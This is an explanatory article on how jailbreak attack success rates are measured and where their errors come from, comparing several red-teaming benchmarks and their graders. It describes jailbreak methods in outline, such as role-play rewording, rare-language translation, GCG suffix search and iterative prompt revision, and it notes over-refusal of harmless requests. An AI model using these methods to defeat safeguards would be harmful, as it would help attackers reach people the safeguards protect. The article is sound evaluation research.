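# Error sources in red-teaming estimates of how often models can be jailbroken

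## What an attack success rate is, and how survey research sorts its errors

Red teaming, in AI safety, means attacking a model to find out where its safeguards fail. Much of it is jailbreaking, which means rewording or disguising a harmful request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. Red teams often report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of tested harmful requests on which the attack was counted as a success. Companies and researchers use the ASR to argue that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard works, or that one attack is more effective than others.

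Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", in which a single transcript of a model giving help it should have refused is enough to show a vulnerability. Most people who use an ASR, however, want to know about requests and attackers beyond the 50 or 100 requests on a test list and the people recruited to send them. That makes an ASR an estimate, like the result of a poll of 1,000 voters, and survey researchers have spent most of a century cataloguing the ways such estimates can be wrong.

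### From one request to a percentage

Suppose one of 50 requests on a list is to write a text message that pretends to be from a parcel company and gets the reader to type in their card details. The request states what the attacker wants and is not yet disguised.

Suppose the attack rewrites the request as part of a scene from a crime novel. (Other attacks leave the wording alone and change the model's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its word choice is.) The rewritten request then goes to the model five times, and each response counts as one attempt. The model refuses on attempts one, two and four. On attempt three it agrees but produces a leaflet on how to spot parcel scams, and on attempt five it writes the scam message.

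A person, a simple rule or another AI model then grades the responses. The crudest graders search for stock refusal phrases and count any response without them as a successful attack, so they count attempts three and five. A grader that compares the response with the original request should count only attempt five.

Last comes a rule for turning graded attempts into a verdict on the request. If only the first attempt counts, this request is a failure for the attacker. If any success in five will do, it is a success. The general form, for n requests and K attempts at each, is

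ASR@K = (number of requests with at least one passing response among K attempts) ÷ n

so the parcel scam adds 1/50, or two percentage points, to ASR@5 and nothing to ASR@1. It adds the same two points as a request on which all five attempts worked. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the name misleads here, because "attack success rate" sounds like the share of attacks that succeed and is really the share of the attacker's goals that some attack achieved.

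The steps also interfere with one another. Some tests save money by stopping at the first success. With the phrase-matching grader, such a test would record the leaflet as a jailbreak, stop at attempt three, and never reach attempt five, where the model would have produced the real scam message.

The choice of grader alone can greatly change the ASR. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three openly downloadable models on the same 50 requests. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. Phrase matching gave it 144 successes in 150 request-and-model pairs, or 96.0%. A language model that scored responses on whether they refused, how specific they were and how convincing they were gave it 4 in 150, or 2.7%. The team reviewed 50 of the responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only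 translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor any help with the request. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a reported ASR depends on the grader, the attack's settings and the model's settings, and that a reader has to know all of them to interpret it.

### Total survey error

In *The Roots and Evolution of the Total Survey Error Concept*, Lyberg and Stukel find the earliest known reference to estimating a whole from a part in the Mahabharata, and date it to about 1000 BC. They treat the sampling theory that Jerzy Neyman published from 1934 onward as the first building block of a proper theory of surveys. His theory is based on the probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. If surveyors reach everyone in such a sample and record the truth about them, a suitably weighted average is right on average, and the surveyors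 can calculate how far chance is likely to move it from the true value.

Real surveys do not meet those conditions. Address lists leave people out, some of the people selected refuse to take part, others misremember, and clerks miscode answers. According to Groves and Lyberg's *Total survey error* (2010), the framework of that name arose early in the history of sample surveys as a way to think through the gaps between the theory's conditions and survey practice.

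The total survey error framework has no single standard form. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) summarises a common version, from a textbook by Robert Groves and co-authors, before adapting it for research on social media data. This version separates errors of representation, which affect how well the people in the data stand for the population, from errors of measurement, which affect how well the data capture what the researcher wanted to know about those people.

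Representation can fail in four ways:

- Coverage error comes from the sampling frame, the list from which the surveyor draws. The frame may omit members of the population or include people who do not belong to it. This error exists before anyone draws a sample.
- Sampling error arises because the surveyor questions only some of the people on the frame, and a different draw would have given a different answer. Groves and his co-authors remark that surveyors introduce this one deliberately, mostly to save money.
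- Nonresponse error arises when people in the sample do not answer and differ from those who do.
- Adjustment error comes from the repair work, when analysts reweight the answers to make up for the other three and get the weights wrong.

On the measurement side, specification error (Groves and his co-authors use the term validity) is a mismatch between the concept and the questions. For instance, a survey about political leaning can ask about something only loosely related to it. Response error occurs when someone understands a good question but still gives a wrong answer, because they cannot remember or would rather not say. Processing error occurs after the answers are collected, for instance when a coder assigns a written answer to the wrong category.

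Some survey research leaves out specification error, which covers mistakes in deciding what to measure. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), a review of practice across US government agencies, uses five sources of error: sampling, nonresponse, coverage, measurement and processing. *Total Survey Error Assessment for Sociodemographic Subgroups*, which examines the 2012 US National Immunization Survey, explicitly excludes specification error. That is defensible for a survey of vaccinations, because people broadly agree on what is being measured. It is harder to defend for jailbreak tests. Chouldechova and colleagues find that many studies go from a loose word like "safety" to a list of prompts and a grader without defining what they measure.

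### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Each of these errors can have a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. The textbook *Bit by Bit*, in *The total survey error framework*, separates the two by imagining the same survey run 1,000 times. Bias is the difference between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth, and variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average.

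The usual measure of total error combines them. Mean squared error is the average of (estimate − truth)². Split the quantity in brackets into (estimate − average estimate) + (average estimate − truth), square it, and take the average over all the repetitions. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average themselves average zero, and what remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance

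Suppose two jailbreak tests estimate a true rate of 30%. Test A uses an error-free grader on 50 randomly drawn requests. It has no bias, and its standard error (the square root of its variance) is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. Test B uses an automatic grader on 1,000 randomly drawn requests, and the grader inflates the rate by 5 points on average. B's standard error is about 1.5 points, so its typical total error is √(5² + 1.5²), or about 5.2 points, which is smaller than A's despite the bias. *Bit by Bit* similarly warns that survey researchers who focus only on avoiding bias can end up with worse estimates.

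B's 95% confidence interval, however, would typically run from about 32% to 38% and miss the true value, because the interval reflects only the variance. More requests would not reduce B's error much. With five times as many requests in both tests, A's typical error falls from 6.5 points to 2.9, while B's falls from 5.2 to 5.0.

### Why most of the components go unmeasured

Survey statisticians have tried to estimate every component of error, add them up and report the total, with mixed results, as the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology recounts. In 1961 Hansen, Hurwitz and Bershad published a model that treated the interviewer as a source of error alongside the respondent. Estimates from it showed that interviewers contributed a good deal of the error in the US census, and the census switched to forms that households filled in themselves and returned by mail. The model was very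 useful in this case, but it left out nonresponse, coverage and question wording.

Later models included more error sources and became harder to use. In 1984 Bailar and Biemer extended the 1961 model but computed no estimates from it, because the errors interact and the parameters are very hard to estimate without assuming that they don't. Brick and colleagues had the same problem in 1994 with a survey of recent college graduates. They gave up on a formal model, judged the sources case by case, and advised against correcting the estimates for response bias, since their evidence on it came from only 500 of the survey's 12,000 respondents. Instead, they recommended using 99% rather than 95% confidence intervals for the statistics most exposed to error.

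The Committee concludes that "no completely satisfactory method exists for estimating total survey error", but adds that nearly every attempt has improved the survey or its users' understanding of its limits. Groves and Lyberg largely agree. They say the framework allows estimates of various components, but these require burdensome special study designs that most surveys do not carry out. They see its lasting value in planning, where it helps designers balance the errors against one another and against cost. Jailbreak testing is a far younger field, so it would be odd to expect more of it.

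### The quantity an attack success rate estimates

Error is the distance between an estimate and the true value, so survey researchers' terms for error are useful only once someone defines that value. A pollster can define it as, for example, the share of registered voters who favour a candidate, but red teams often have no definition of the true value they are estimating.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are facts about the patients in the trial. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about patients outside the trial, whose survival rates the figures only estimate. It also assumes that three-year survival is the right measure, though side effects or cost might matter too. Calling a jailbreak with a 65% ASR better than one with a 40%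 ASR requires the same generalization and the same kind of assumption, and jailbreak studies tend to make both without comment.

Their remedy is to write down a probabilistic threat model before testing. A threat model, in computer security, states who is attacking and with what means. Theirs has three components:

- a true success criterion, s, which settles for any response whether it really is the undesirable behaviour in question;
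- a distribution over requests, D, which says what harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each carries;
- the conditions of attack, C, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including how the attacker may build the attack.

The rule for counting attempts completes the definition of the target quantity, which is the probability that, for a request drawn from D and attacked under C, at least one of K responses satisfies s. For the parcel scam, s might require a message that a scammer could send without editing. D might be the fraud requests that people without technical skills make, weighted by how often they make them. C might limit the attacker to an ordinary chat window, five tries and published attacks. Changing any of these changes the true value, even if the model stays the same.

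A test has to use a finite list of requests in place of D and a grader in place of s. The conclusion is about s, but nobody running the test can observe it directly.

A definition can be precise and still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply this definition without error, but the resulting ASR would not measure safety. They call this failure a conceptual gap and distinguish it from measurement error. In survey terms it is specification error, and improving the grader or the sample will not reduce it.

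The choice of population matters just as much, and it is easy to leave unstated. For ordinary AI benchmarks, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the specific questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they have to allow for the choice of questions. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An ASR can be read in the same two ways. The result has error from sampling requests if the 50 requests stand for harmful requests in general, but not if they are the entire population of interest, because the test is then a census.

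### The survey errors, step by step

With a target quantity in place, each of the survey errors finds a step in the jailbreak test.

| Survey error | In a survey | Step of the jailbreak test | Example there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The questions capture a different concept from the one in the conclusion | Defining success, population, conditions and number of attempts | The test counts any non-refusal; the conclusion is about usable help for criminals |
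| Coverage | The frame omits part of the population or includes outsiders | Assembling the requests and the attacks | The list has no fraud requests, or has harmless ones; the team lacks a strong attack |
| Sampling | Surveyors question only some people on the frame | Drawing the requests | Another 50 requests would have given another rate |
| Nonresponse | Selected people do not answer | Running the model | A time-out or software fault leaves nothing to grade |
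| Adjustment | The weights are wrong | Combining requests into one rate | Every type of harm counts equally, though attackers favour a few |
| Response | People misremember or shade the truth | Generating responses | The model runs with settings that its users never meet |
| Processing | Coders misclassify written answers | Grading | The grader passes the scam-spotting leaflet as a scam |

Others have used the framework outside surveys. Sen and colleagues applied it to traces of online behaviour, where the platform acts as the sampling frame. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) bases a scheme on it that covers the repeatability of AI evaluations and leaves the correctness of graders to separate checks.

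The survey framework fits the requests and the grader best. Requests form a population, a list covers part of it, and a team tests some of the list, so the survey mathematics applies unchanged. But red teams usually don't draw their requests at random. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests that earlier researchers had picked from a larger collection to remove near-duplicates. That is sensible, but computing a standard error from those 50 assumes they were drawn at random from a population that nobody has listed.

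A grader, like a survey's coder, turns free text into a category and makes the same errors. Graders account for most of the measurement error in jailbreak testing, meaning the difference between the recorded outcome of an attempt and the true one. Survey researchers address measurement error with record checks, comparing people's answers with an outside source such as police files. Red teams can similarly compare a grader's verdicts with careful human labels. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology cautions that the outside source is never free of error. The same is true of human labels.

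Other rows of the table fit jailbreak tests less well. A refusal counts as missing data in a poll, but in a jailbreak test it is a result, and the one the developer wants. Messing dropped three refusals from an analysis of safety ratings and kept 141 responses, which does little harm in a study of how far graders disagree. Doing the same when computing an ASR would remove failed attacks from the denominator and raise the rate.

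Response error is hard to apply to models for a different reason. A person who misreports their income has a true income to compare with the answer, but a model's response is itself the behaviour being measured. Smith, a survey methodologist, observes that people commonly stretch total survey error to cover differences between true values as well as differences between a true value and a measured one. That distinction helps with sampling temperature, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 0.8 for two of their models and 0.6 for the third. These are different attack conditions with different target quantities, so error arises only if someone treats a rate measured at one setting as the rate at another.

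The survey analogy fits attackers least well. Pollsters choose respondents at random so that people's eagerness to be heard doesn't affect the result. Attackers are not a random sample of any population. They look at the model's responses, drop what failed, copy what worked for others, and try again. Chouldechova and colleagues handle this by stipulating what the attacker can do in the conditions C of their threat model, so the ASR estimates how often such an attacker succeeds. This is coherent, but it leaves open how well the result applies to other attackers. Whether the space of attacks can be sampled at all is a separate dispute.

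It also changes the direction of the error. Omitting requests from the list can move the average either way, but when the target is the success of the best attack available, omitting attacks can only leave the result unchanged or make it too low, because the best of a smaller set is never better than the best of the whole. The gap can also widen with time. The US Energy Information Administration used to compare its petroleum survey with outside records, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology reports that the two had always differed by about 4%. The difference grew to 7% because new kinds of company had begun making gasoline by methods the survey did not cover. A red team's collection of attacks can go out of date in the same way, and unlike the gasoline companies, attackers have a direct interest in finding methods the testers have not covered.

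## The case for standard benchmarks, and what benchmarks and developers report

Many of these errors would matter less if every team ran the same test. If two models were tested with the same requests, grader and settings, a reader could use the results to judge which is harder to jailbreak, even if both rates were poor estimates of what real attackers can do.

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue at length for standard benchmarks. They found that ten papers on automated attacks used at least nine evaluation methods. One team graded the responses to 40 requests by hand, another used GPT-4 to grade responses to 50, and a third used a different model for 390. The papers also rarely compared the same attacks, so nobody could combine their results into one ranking.

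Mazeika and colleagues also found that earlier papers had not standardised the length at which the software cuts off a model's response. With phrase-matching graders, changing this limit moved the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%, presumably because a longer response has more room for one of the listed refusal phrases. For this reason, they called comparisons across papers "effectively meaningless" and fixed the limit at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

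### Why an imperfect shared test can still be useful

The statistical argument for standard benchmarks is that errors common to both sides of a comparison cancel. If a grader inflates every model's rate by 8 percentage points, models with true rates of 30% and 40% score 38% and 48%, and the difference is still 10 points. If two developers used different graders, the measured difference between their models would also include the difference between the graders.

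Using the same requests also reduces the random part of the error. If two models are tested on separate random lists of 100 requests and have jailbreak rates of 30% and 40%, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points. If both models get the same 100 requests, and the weaker one fails on all 30 that jailbreak the stronger one plus 10 more, the standard error falls to 3 points, because an unusually difficult list is difficult for both. Real models' failures overlap less than this, so the gain is usually smaller.

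By running 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, Mazeika and colleagues could also show patterns that isolated tests could not. Every attack had a low ASR on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. They found no relation between size and ASR within model families, although earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack.

They then trained a model to resist GCG, an attack that searches automatically for text to add to a request. GCG's ASR was 5.9% on the new model, compared with 31.8% on Meta's Llama 2 7B. The improvement was smaller for attacks that work differently from GCG, so a developer who had tested only with GCG would have overrated the defence.

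A standard benchmark also keeps people with a stake in the result from choosing the test. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried 37 attacks on three models and usually got much lower scores than the attacks' inventors had reported. They attribute the discrepancy to inventors having to create their own benchmarks.

### Four lists of requests

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the GCG attack and AdvBench, the most reused list. Existing adversarial tests tried to make language models fail at tasks such as sentiment analysis, but the GCG team wanted to measure harmful output. They wrote 50 harmful requests themselves and had a model without safety training produce more, showing it five examples at a time. AdvBench contains 500 requests, on themes such as cybercrime, discrimination and misinformation,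 and 500 harmful sentences that the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly.

Three more benchmarks followed in early 2024, each partly a response to faults in lists like AdvBench, such as duplicates and requests that a search engine could answer. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues summarized the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote requests by hand from the summary. The final set has 510 requests in seven categories of harm: 200 plain requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 with background documents, and 110 with an image. The documents and images are meant to make the requests too specific for an attacker to simply look up the answers. One team member searched Google and found answers to half of a sample of 20 AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 HarmBench requests with background documents.

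StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues' benchmark, has 313 requests in six categories that all the major providers prohibit. The team wrote 70% of them and took the rest from earlier sources, including 10% from AdvBench. They kept only requests that the latest models refused and that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour. The second requirement makes responses easy to check and keeps the published answers from being dangerous, but it also excludes requests that need rare expertise, which a developer worried about weapons would most want to test.

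In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) used a smaller list of 100 requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's policies. They wrote 55 of the requests and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. They mainly criticized earlier work because others could not reproduce it, since many researchers withheld their attack prompts or relied on commercial models that kept changing. They therefore publish the prompts and responses behind each result.

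They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, which helps reveal when a model gets a low ASR by refusing nearly everything. Three of their four attacks each jailbroke Llama 2 at most 3% of the time, but the model also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

### What counts as a success

The four benchmarks do not share a definition of success. The AdvBench paper counts any reasonable attempt to carry out the request and accepts that a person may have to decide. Mazeika and colleagues likewise count a response if the model clearly tried, even if the code it wrote doesn't run, because they want to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence. Souly and colleagues want to know how much the attacker gains, so for them a useless answer is worth no more than a refusal. Their grader computes

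score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model agrees to write the parcel scam but produces a clumsy message that would fool almost nobody, and the grader gives it 2 out of 5 on both ratings. Each rating rescales to 0.25, so the response scores 0.25. Under HarmBench's criteria it would probably be a full success.

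These two target quantities suit different purposes. A developer checking whether refusal training works might prefer the first. Someone estimating harm should prefer the second, particularly because Souly and colleagues found that attacks which overcome refusals also tend to make models less capable. They ran the same attacks on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and the attacks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

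All three 2024 teams checked their graders against human judgments. HarmBench's grader is a version of Llama 2 13B trained on GPT-4's verdicts over 15 rounds. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 responses, compared with 69.9% for AdvBench-style phrase matching. Souly and colleagues paid five people to label 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, their grader was off by 0.077 on average and overstated success by 0.012, compared with an overstatement of 0.484 for phrase matching.

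Chao and colleagues compared six graders on 300 responses labelled by three experts, who agreed about 95% of the time. They chose Llama 3 70B with written instructions, which matched the experts' majority label on 90.7% of responses. It graded 11.6% of the real failures as successes and 5.5% of the real successes as failures. GPT-4 did about as well, but they wanted a grader that its owner could not alter or withdraw.

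HarmBench's grader agreed with the experts on only 78.3% of those 300 responses. It wrongly flagged many of the 100 harmless items that Chao and colleagues had included to test for false alarms. Yet on the responses that Souly and colleagues collected, it was nearly as accurate as their own grader. Agreement evidently depends on which responses are graded, so later users cannot assume that the grader will reach 93.2% on other tests.

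### Attempts and settings

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both set the target model to give the same response every time it sees the same prompt, but they count different things. HarmBench's ASR is the share of attack prompts that work, and an attack may produce several prompts for one request. JailbreakBench grades one final prompt per request and puts no limit on the search that produced it. One of its attacks, PAIR, uses a second model to revise the request repeatedly, up to 90 times in the settings Chao and colleagues used. The published figure can therefore look like an ASR@1 even though the attacker had dozens of attempts. Chao and colleagues also report the average number of queries, which for PAIR was 34 on one model and 88 on another.

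The AdvBench paper reports that a single GCG text string jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 47.4% of requests. The figure rose to 86.6% when the team counted a request as a success if any of several strings worked.

Output limits also differ. Chao and colleagues let the model write 150 tokens, while HarmBench allows 512. Each limit is standard in the sense that it is the same for everyone who uses that benchmark.

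Benchmarks can give very different success rates for the same attack on the same model. For GCG against Llama 2 7B, the original paper reports 56% for attacks on individual requests, Mazeika and colleagues report 31.8%, and Chao and colleagues report 3%. Chao and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to more difficult requests and a stricter grader. Supporters of standardisation can fairly cite this spread as evidence that comparing rates across tests is misleading. But other researchers adopted all three benchmarks as standards, so using a standard benchmark does not help much until people agree on which one.

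They had not done so by 2026. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, from February of that year, still presents HarmBench as a standardised framework. Nguyen and colleagues took their 50 requests from AdvBench and tested three models, two of which dated from 2023. They graded responses using StrongREJECT's instructions, but with a different language model from the one Souly and colleagues had validated, and they point out that the original accuracy checks therefore do not apply. Combining parts of existing benchmarks is sensible for a team with limited time, but it produces another set-up that nobody else has used.

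### AILuminate and its jailbreak test

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has made the most ambitious attempt at a single standard. It released a draft safety benchmark in 2024, and its developers listed ways the draft could give people a false sense of safety. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to fix those problems in the next version, AILuminate. At its launch, Camille François, a professor at Columbia University, described such benchmarks as a step towards "fostering trust across an often-fractured AI safety ecosystem" (quoted in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024).

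AILuminate's main test measures ordinary safety, without jailbreaks. MLCommons lists 24,000 prompts per language in 12 hazard categories. Half are public, for practice, and half are secret so that developers cannot train on them. Models get a grade from Poor to Excellent. Most grades depend on comparison with a reference model. "Good", for example, means a model gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference model. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, which is under 0.1% violating responses.

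AILuminate version 1.0 used a panel of AI graders. Messing, who is affiliated with MLCommons, reports that a single grader trained by the organisation has replaced the panel since version 1.2 and always gives the same verdict on the same response. MLCommons' benchmark page still described a panel in mid-2026, so anyone comparing AILuminate grades needs to check the version number.

A single fixed grader makes results repeatable. In Messing's analysis of 141 AILuminate responses, the choice among three AI graders was the largest source of variance in the average rating, at 43.8%. Fixing the grader removes that variation from the published results, but any bias in the chosen grader remains, and readers can no longer see it in the disagreement between graders.

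The jailbreak test is a separate, less mature benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) applied every attack in their collection to each of 1,200 public AILuminate prompts. Their headline measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of acceptable responses without attacks minus the share with them. Across 39 text models, the average share fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 points. The attacks lowered every model's score, and 35 models dropped by at least one grade.

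The team could not reuse the AILuminate panel because its designers had tuned it for tests in which most responses are acceptable, and some of its members could not process the longest attack prompts. The team compared five replacements on 921 labelled items and chose a single AI model with written instructions. This model missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. Goel and colleagues say this accuracy would be too low for a version 1.0, and MLCommons advises against using the results for high-stakes decisions.

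MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, but released version 0.7 in February instead. MLCommons (2026) presents version 0.7 as a method for classifying attacks before testing them, in place of ad hoc collections. That summer, the organisation's benchmark pages still listed version 0.5, marked as a draft.

### What readers get with each rate

The table compares the tests on what a reader needs to interpret a rate. Souly and colleagues give a worst-case margin of error for their benchmark of 4.6 percentage points at 90% confidence, calculated as 1.64 × √(0.25 ÷ 313). The last column applies the same formula to the other lists. The formula covers only sampling error and assumes a random draw.

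| Test | Requests | What one result is based on | Attacker | Grader and its reported accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 | One attack string, or the best of several | Automated search | Refusal phrases and human judgement; phrase matching later agreed with people on 70% and 56% of two other sets | ±3.7 points |
| HarmBench | 400 text, 110 image | Share of attack prompts that work, one response each | 18 fixed methods | Trained Llama 2 13B; 93.2% agreement | ±4.1 points (text) |
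| JailbreakBench | 100 | One final prompt after an unlimited search | Any method that researchers submit | Llama 3 70B with instructions; 90.7% agreement | ±8.2 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Average score from 0 to 1 for each attack | 37 attacks | GPT-4o mini with instructions; average error 0.077 | ±4.6 points |
| AILuminate jailbreak v0.5 | 1,200 | Average over all attacks | Undisclosed set of publicly known attacks | One AI model with instructions; misses 17.1%, wrongly flags 29.7% | ±2.4 points |

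Grader accuracy is the best reported item here, though reporting it was far from routine before 2024. Intervals are less well reported. JailbreakBench gives its results as percentages without intervals, and the two leading attacks on Vicuna, at 90% and 89%, differ by one request. For the 50-request subset of AdvBench that Nguyen and colleagues used, the margin would be 11.6 points. AILuminate's test has the smallest margin in the table but the least accurate grader of the last four, so a reader who went by the margin alone would trust it too much.

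These tests are little help to a customer who wants a jailbreak rate for a particular commercial model. MLCommons publishes ordinary safety grades for named systems, but under its policy for drafts, it runs the jailbreak test only on openly downloadable models and withholds their names. Chao and colleagues did test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they mention that Google's Gemini 1.5 team used their benchmark. Goel and colleagues argue that the general lack of such figures gives companies less reason to keep improving, because a company that fixes jailbreaks quickly has no independent result to show its customers.

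For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading commercial models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, rather than how often jailbreak attempts succeed.

Measuring the cost of a successful jailbreak has an advantage over measuring the attack success rate (ASR) when a determined attacker nearly always gets through, because the cost could still differ a great deal between models. When Souly and colleagues chose the best of their attacks for each request, average scores were 0.95 to 0.99 on all three models, which leaves almost no room to tell the models apart. Extra attempts also add to the cost, whereas they only raise an ASR.

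Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes still requires a grader and rules about what to include. Chao and colleagues report that one attack needed two queries on average to jailbreak Vicuna. That figure leaves out the work of preparing the attack's template and starting text, which the attacker writes once and then reuses. If that work were counted, the first jailbreak would take far more effort than later ones.

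### What a common test would leave open

If everyone used one benchmark and followed its rules exactly, differences in output length, request lists and grading instructions would disappear from comparisons, and so would much of the freedom to pick a flattering test. That would be an improvement on the nine set-ups that Mazeika and colleagues found.

The shared grader would remain a problem. Goel and colleagues used the same grader with and without attacks to ensure "strict comparability", but its errors cancel only if they are the same size in both conditions. MLCommons' own figures suggest that they often aren't. A grader that wrongly flags 29.7% of acceptable responses should give a violation rate of about 30% even for models that never misbehave, but the 39 models averaged 20.1% without attacks. The grader must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of those responses than of the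 921 items used to check it, which the team had modified with the attack techniques. If attacks make the grader less accurate, some of the 19.8-point Resilience Gap may come from the grader rather than the models.

Popular benchmarks also attract people who optimise for them. Mazeika and colleagues prohibit attackers from tuning on the official grader and supply a second one for practice. On the human-labelled responses, the official grader made 41 errors and the practice grader made 51, with 26 in common. They take this as a sign that the two graders are distinct enough. If the errors were independent, though, the graders would share only three or four on average. An attack tuned to fool the practice grader could well fool the official one too.

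Standardising the attacks is harder still, and supporters of benchmarks disagree about whether to try. Chao and colleagues leave the attacks open because a good attacker adapts to the defence. They warn that reusing prompts made for an undefended model gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Mazeika and colleagues fix the attacks. They leave defences such as input and output filters out of their main comparison, because testing those properly would take attacks designed for each one, even though they describe filtering as the most widely used defence in deployed products.

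*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. Even when the set is current, someone has to decide how to weight the attacks. AILuminate's jailbreak test weights them equally, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that including weak attacks dampens the effect of strong ones. If one attack always defeats a model and nine others never do, the model's average ASR is 10%, and adding ten more useless attacks would halve that to 5%. Everyone who ran the test would get the same 5%, but an attacker who knew the one effective attack would succeed every time.

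## The case against comparing attack success rates, and the proposed alternatives

Two teams can agree that a model's attack success rate (ASR) is 5% and both be wrong about how safe the model is. Critics of ASR comparisons draw different conclusions from this. Some would compare rates only after checking that each one measures the right quantity, and some would publish a curve or a range instead of a single number. Others think that red teaming is for finding failures and is unsuited to producing rates. Many of these critics also want common standards, so they don't entirely oppose the people who build benchmarks.

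### Two conditions for a fair comparison

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two ASRs are meant to measure. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its intended quantity.

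Their clinical-trial analogy shows how coherence can fail. Suppose the researchers had measured the 65% survival on the new treatment over two years but the 40% on the standard one over three. More patients are alive after two years than after three on any treatment, so the new one could have the higher figure without being better. If the same share of surviving patients died each year, 40% survival at three years would mean about 54% at two, and the new treatment's lead would shrink from 25 points to 11. A larger trial would make both percentages more precise, but they would still cover different periods.

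Some published jailbreak studies compare attacks that were given very different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study by Huang and co-authors that reported an attack success rate of 89% for a new attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The new attack varies the model's settings. For each request, the researchers drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392. GCG got one response per request. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the number of attempts could account for much of the new attack's lead. A fairer test would have let GCG use 392 of the 500 text strings it tried during its search.

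A standard benchmark would have prevented that mistake by fixing the number of attempts. It would not guarantee measurement validity, because a shared grader's errors can distort one model's ASR more than another's. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. On model A, it recognizes 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On model B, the figures are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. Model B looks much less safe, although the two models are equally easy to jailbreak and were tested the same way.

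Changing the grader has reversed which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and co-authors for one attack on two models. A rule-based grader gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Using the same grader for both models doesn't ensure a correct ranking, since at least one of these graders ranked them wrongly.

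They also doubt that HarmBench's fixed response length solves the underlying problem. Adding words rarely makes a harmful response harmless, so if the ASR falls as responses get longer, the grader is probably at fault, and fixing the length only makes its errors more uniform.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure twice is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. Repeating a benchmark on a new version of a model doesn't give a valid comparison if the developer trained that version on the benchmark's questions. And a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, though it should define toxic speech the same way for both.

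Supporters of benchmarks can reply that developers still have to decide whether a new version is safe enough to replace the last one, and regulators may have to review that decision. If developers and regulators reject every comparison made with an imperfect grader, they may end up relying on a few testers' impressions. Two versions of one model also tend to be more alike than two companies' models, so the grader's errors are more likely to cancel when the versions are compared.

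This is a good argument for running the test, but a weaker one for trusting a small difference. A safety update changes the responses to harmful requests that the grader has to interpret. If the old version refused flatly and the new one offers harmless advice instead, the grader may wrongly count the advice as compliance. The developer can check for this error by having people label a sample of responses from both versions.

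### Curves and ranges in place of one number

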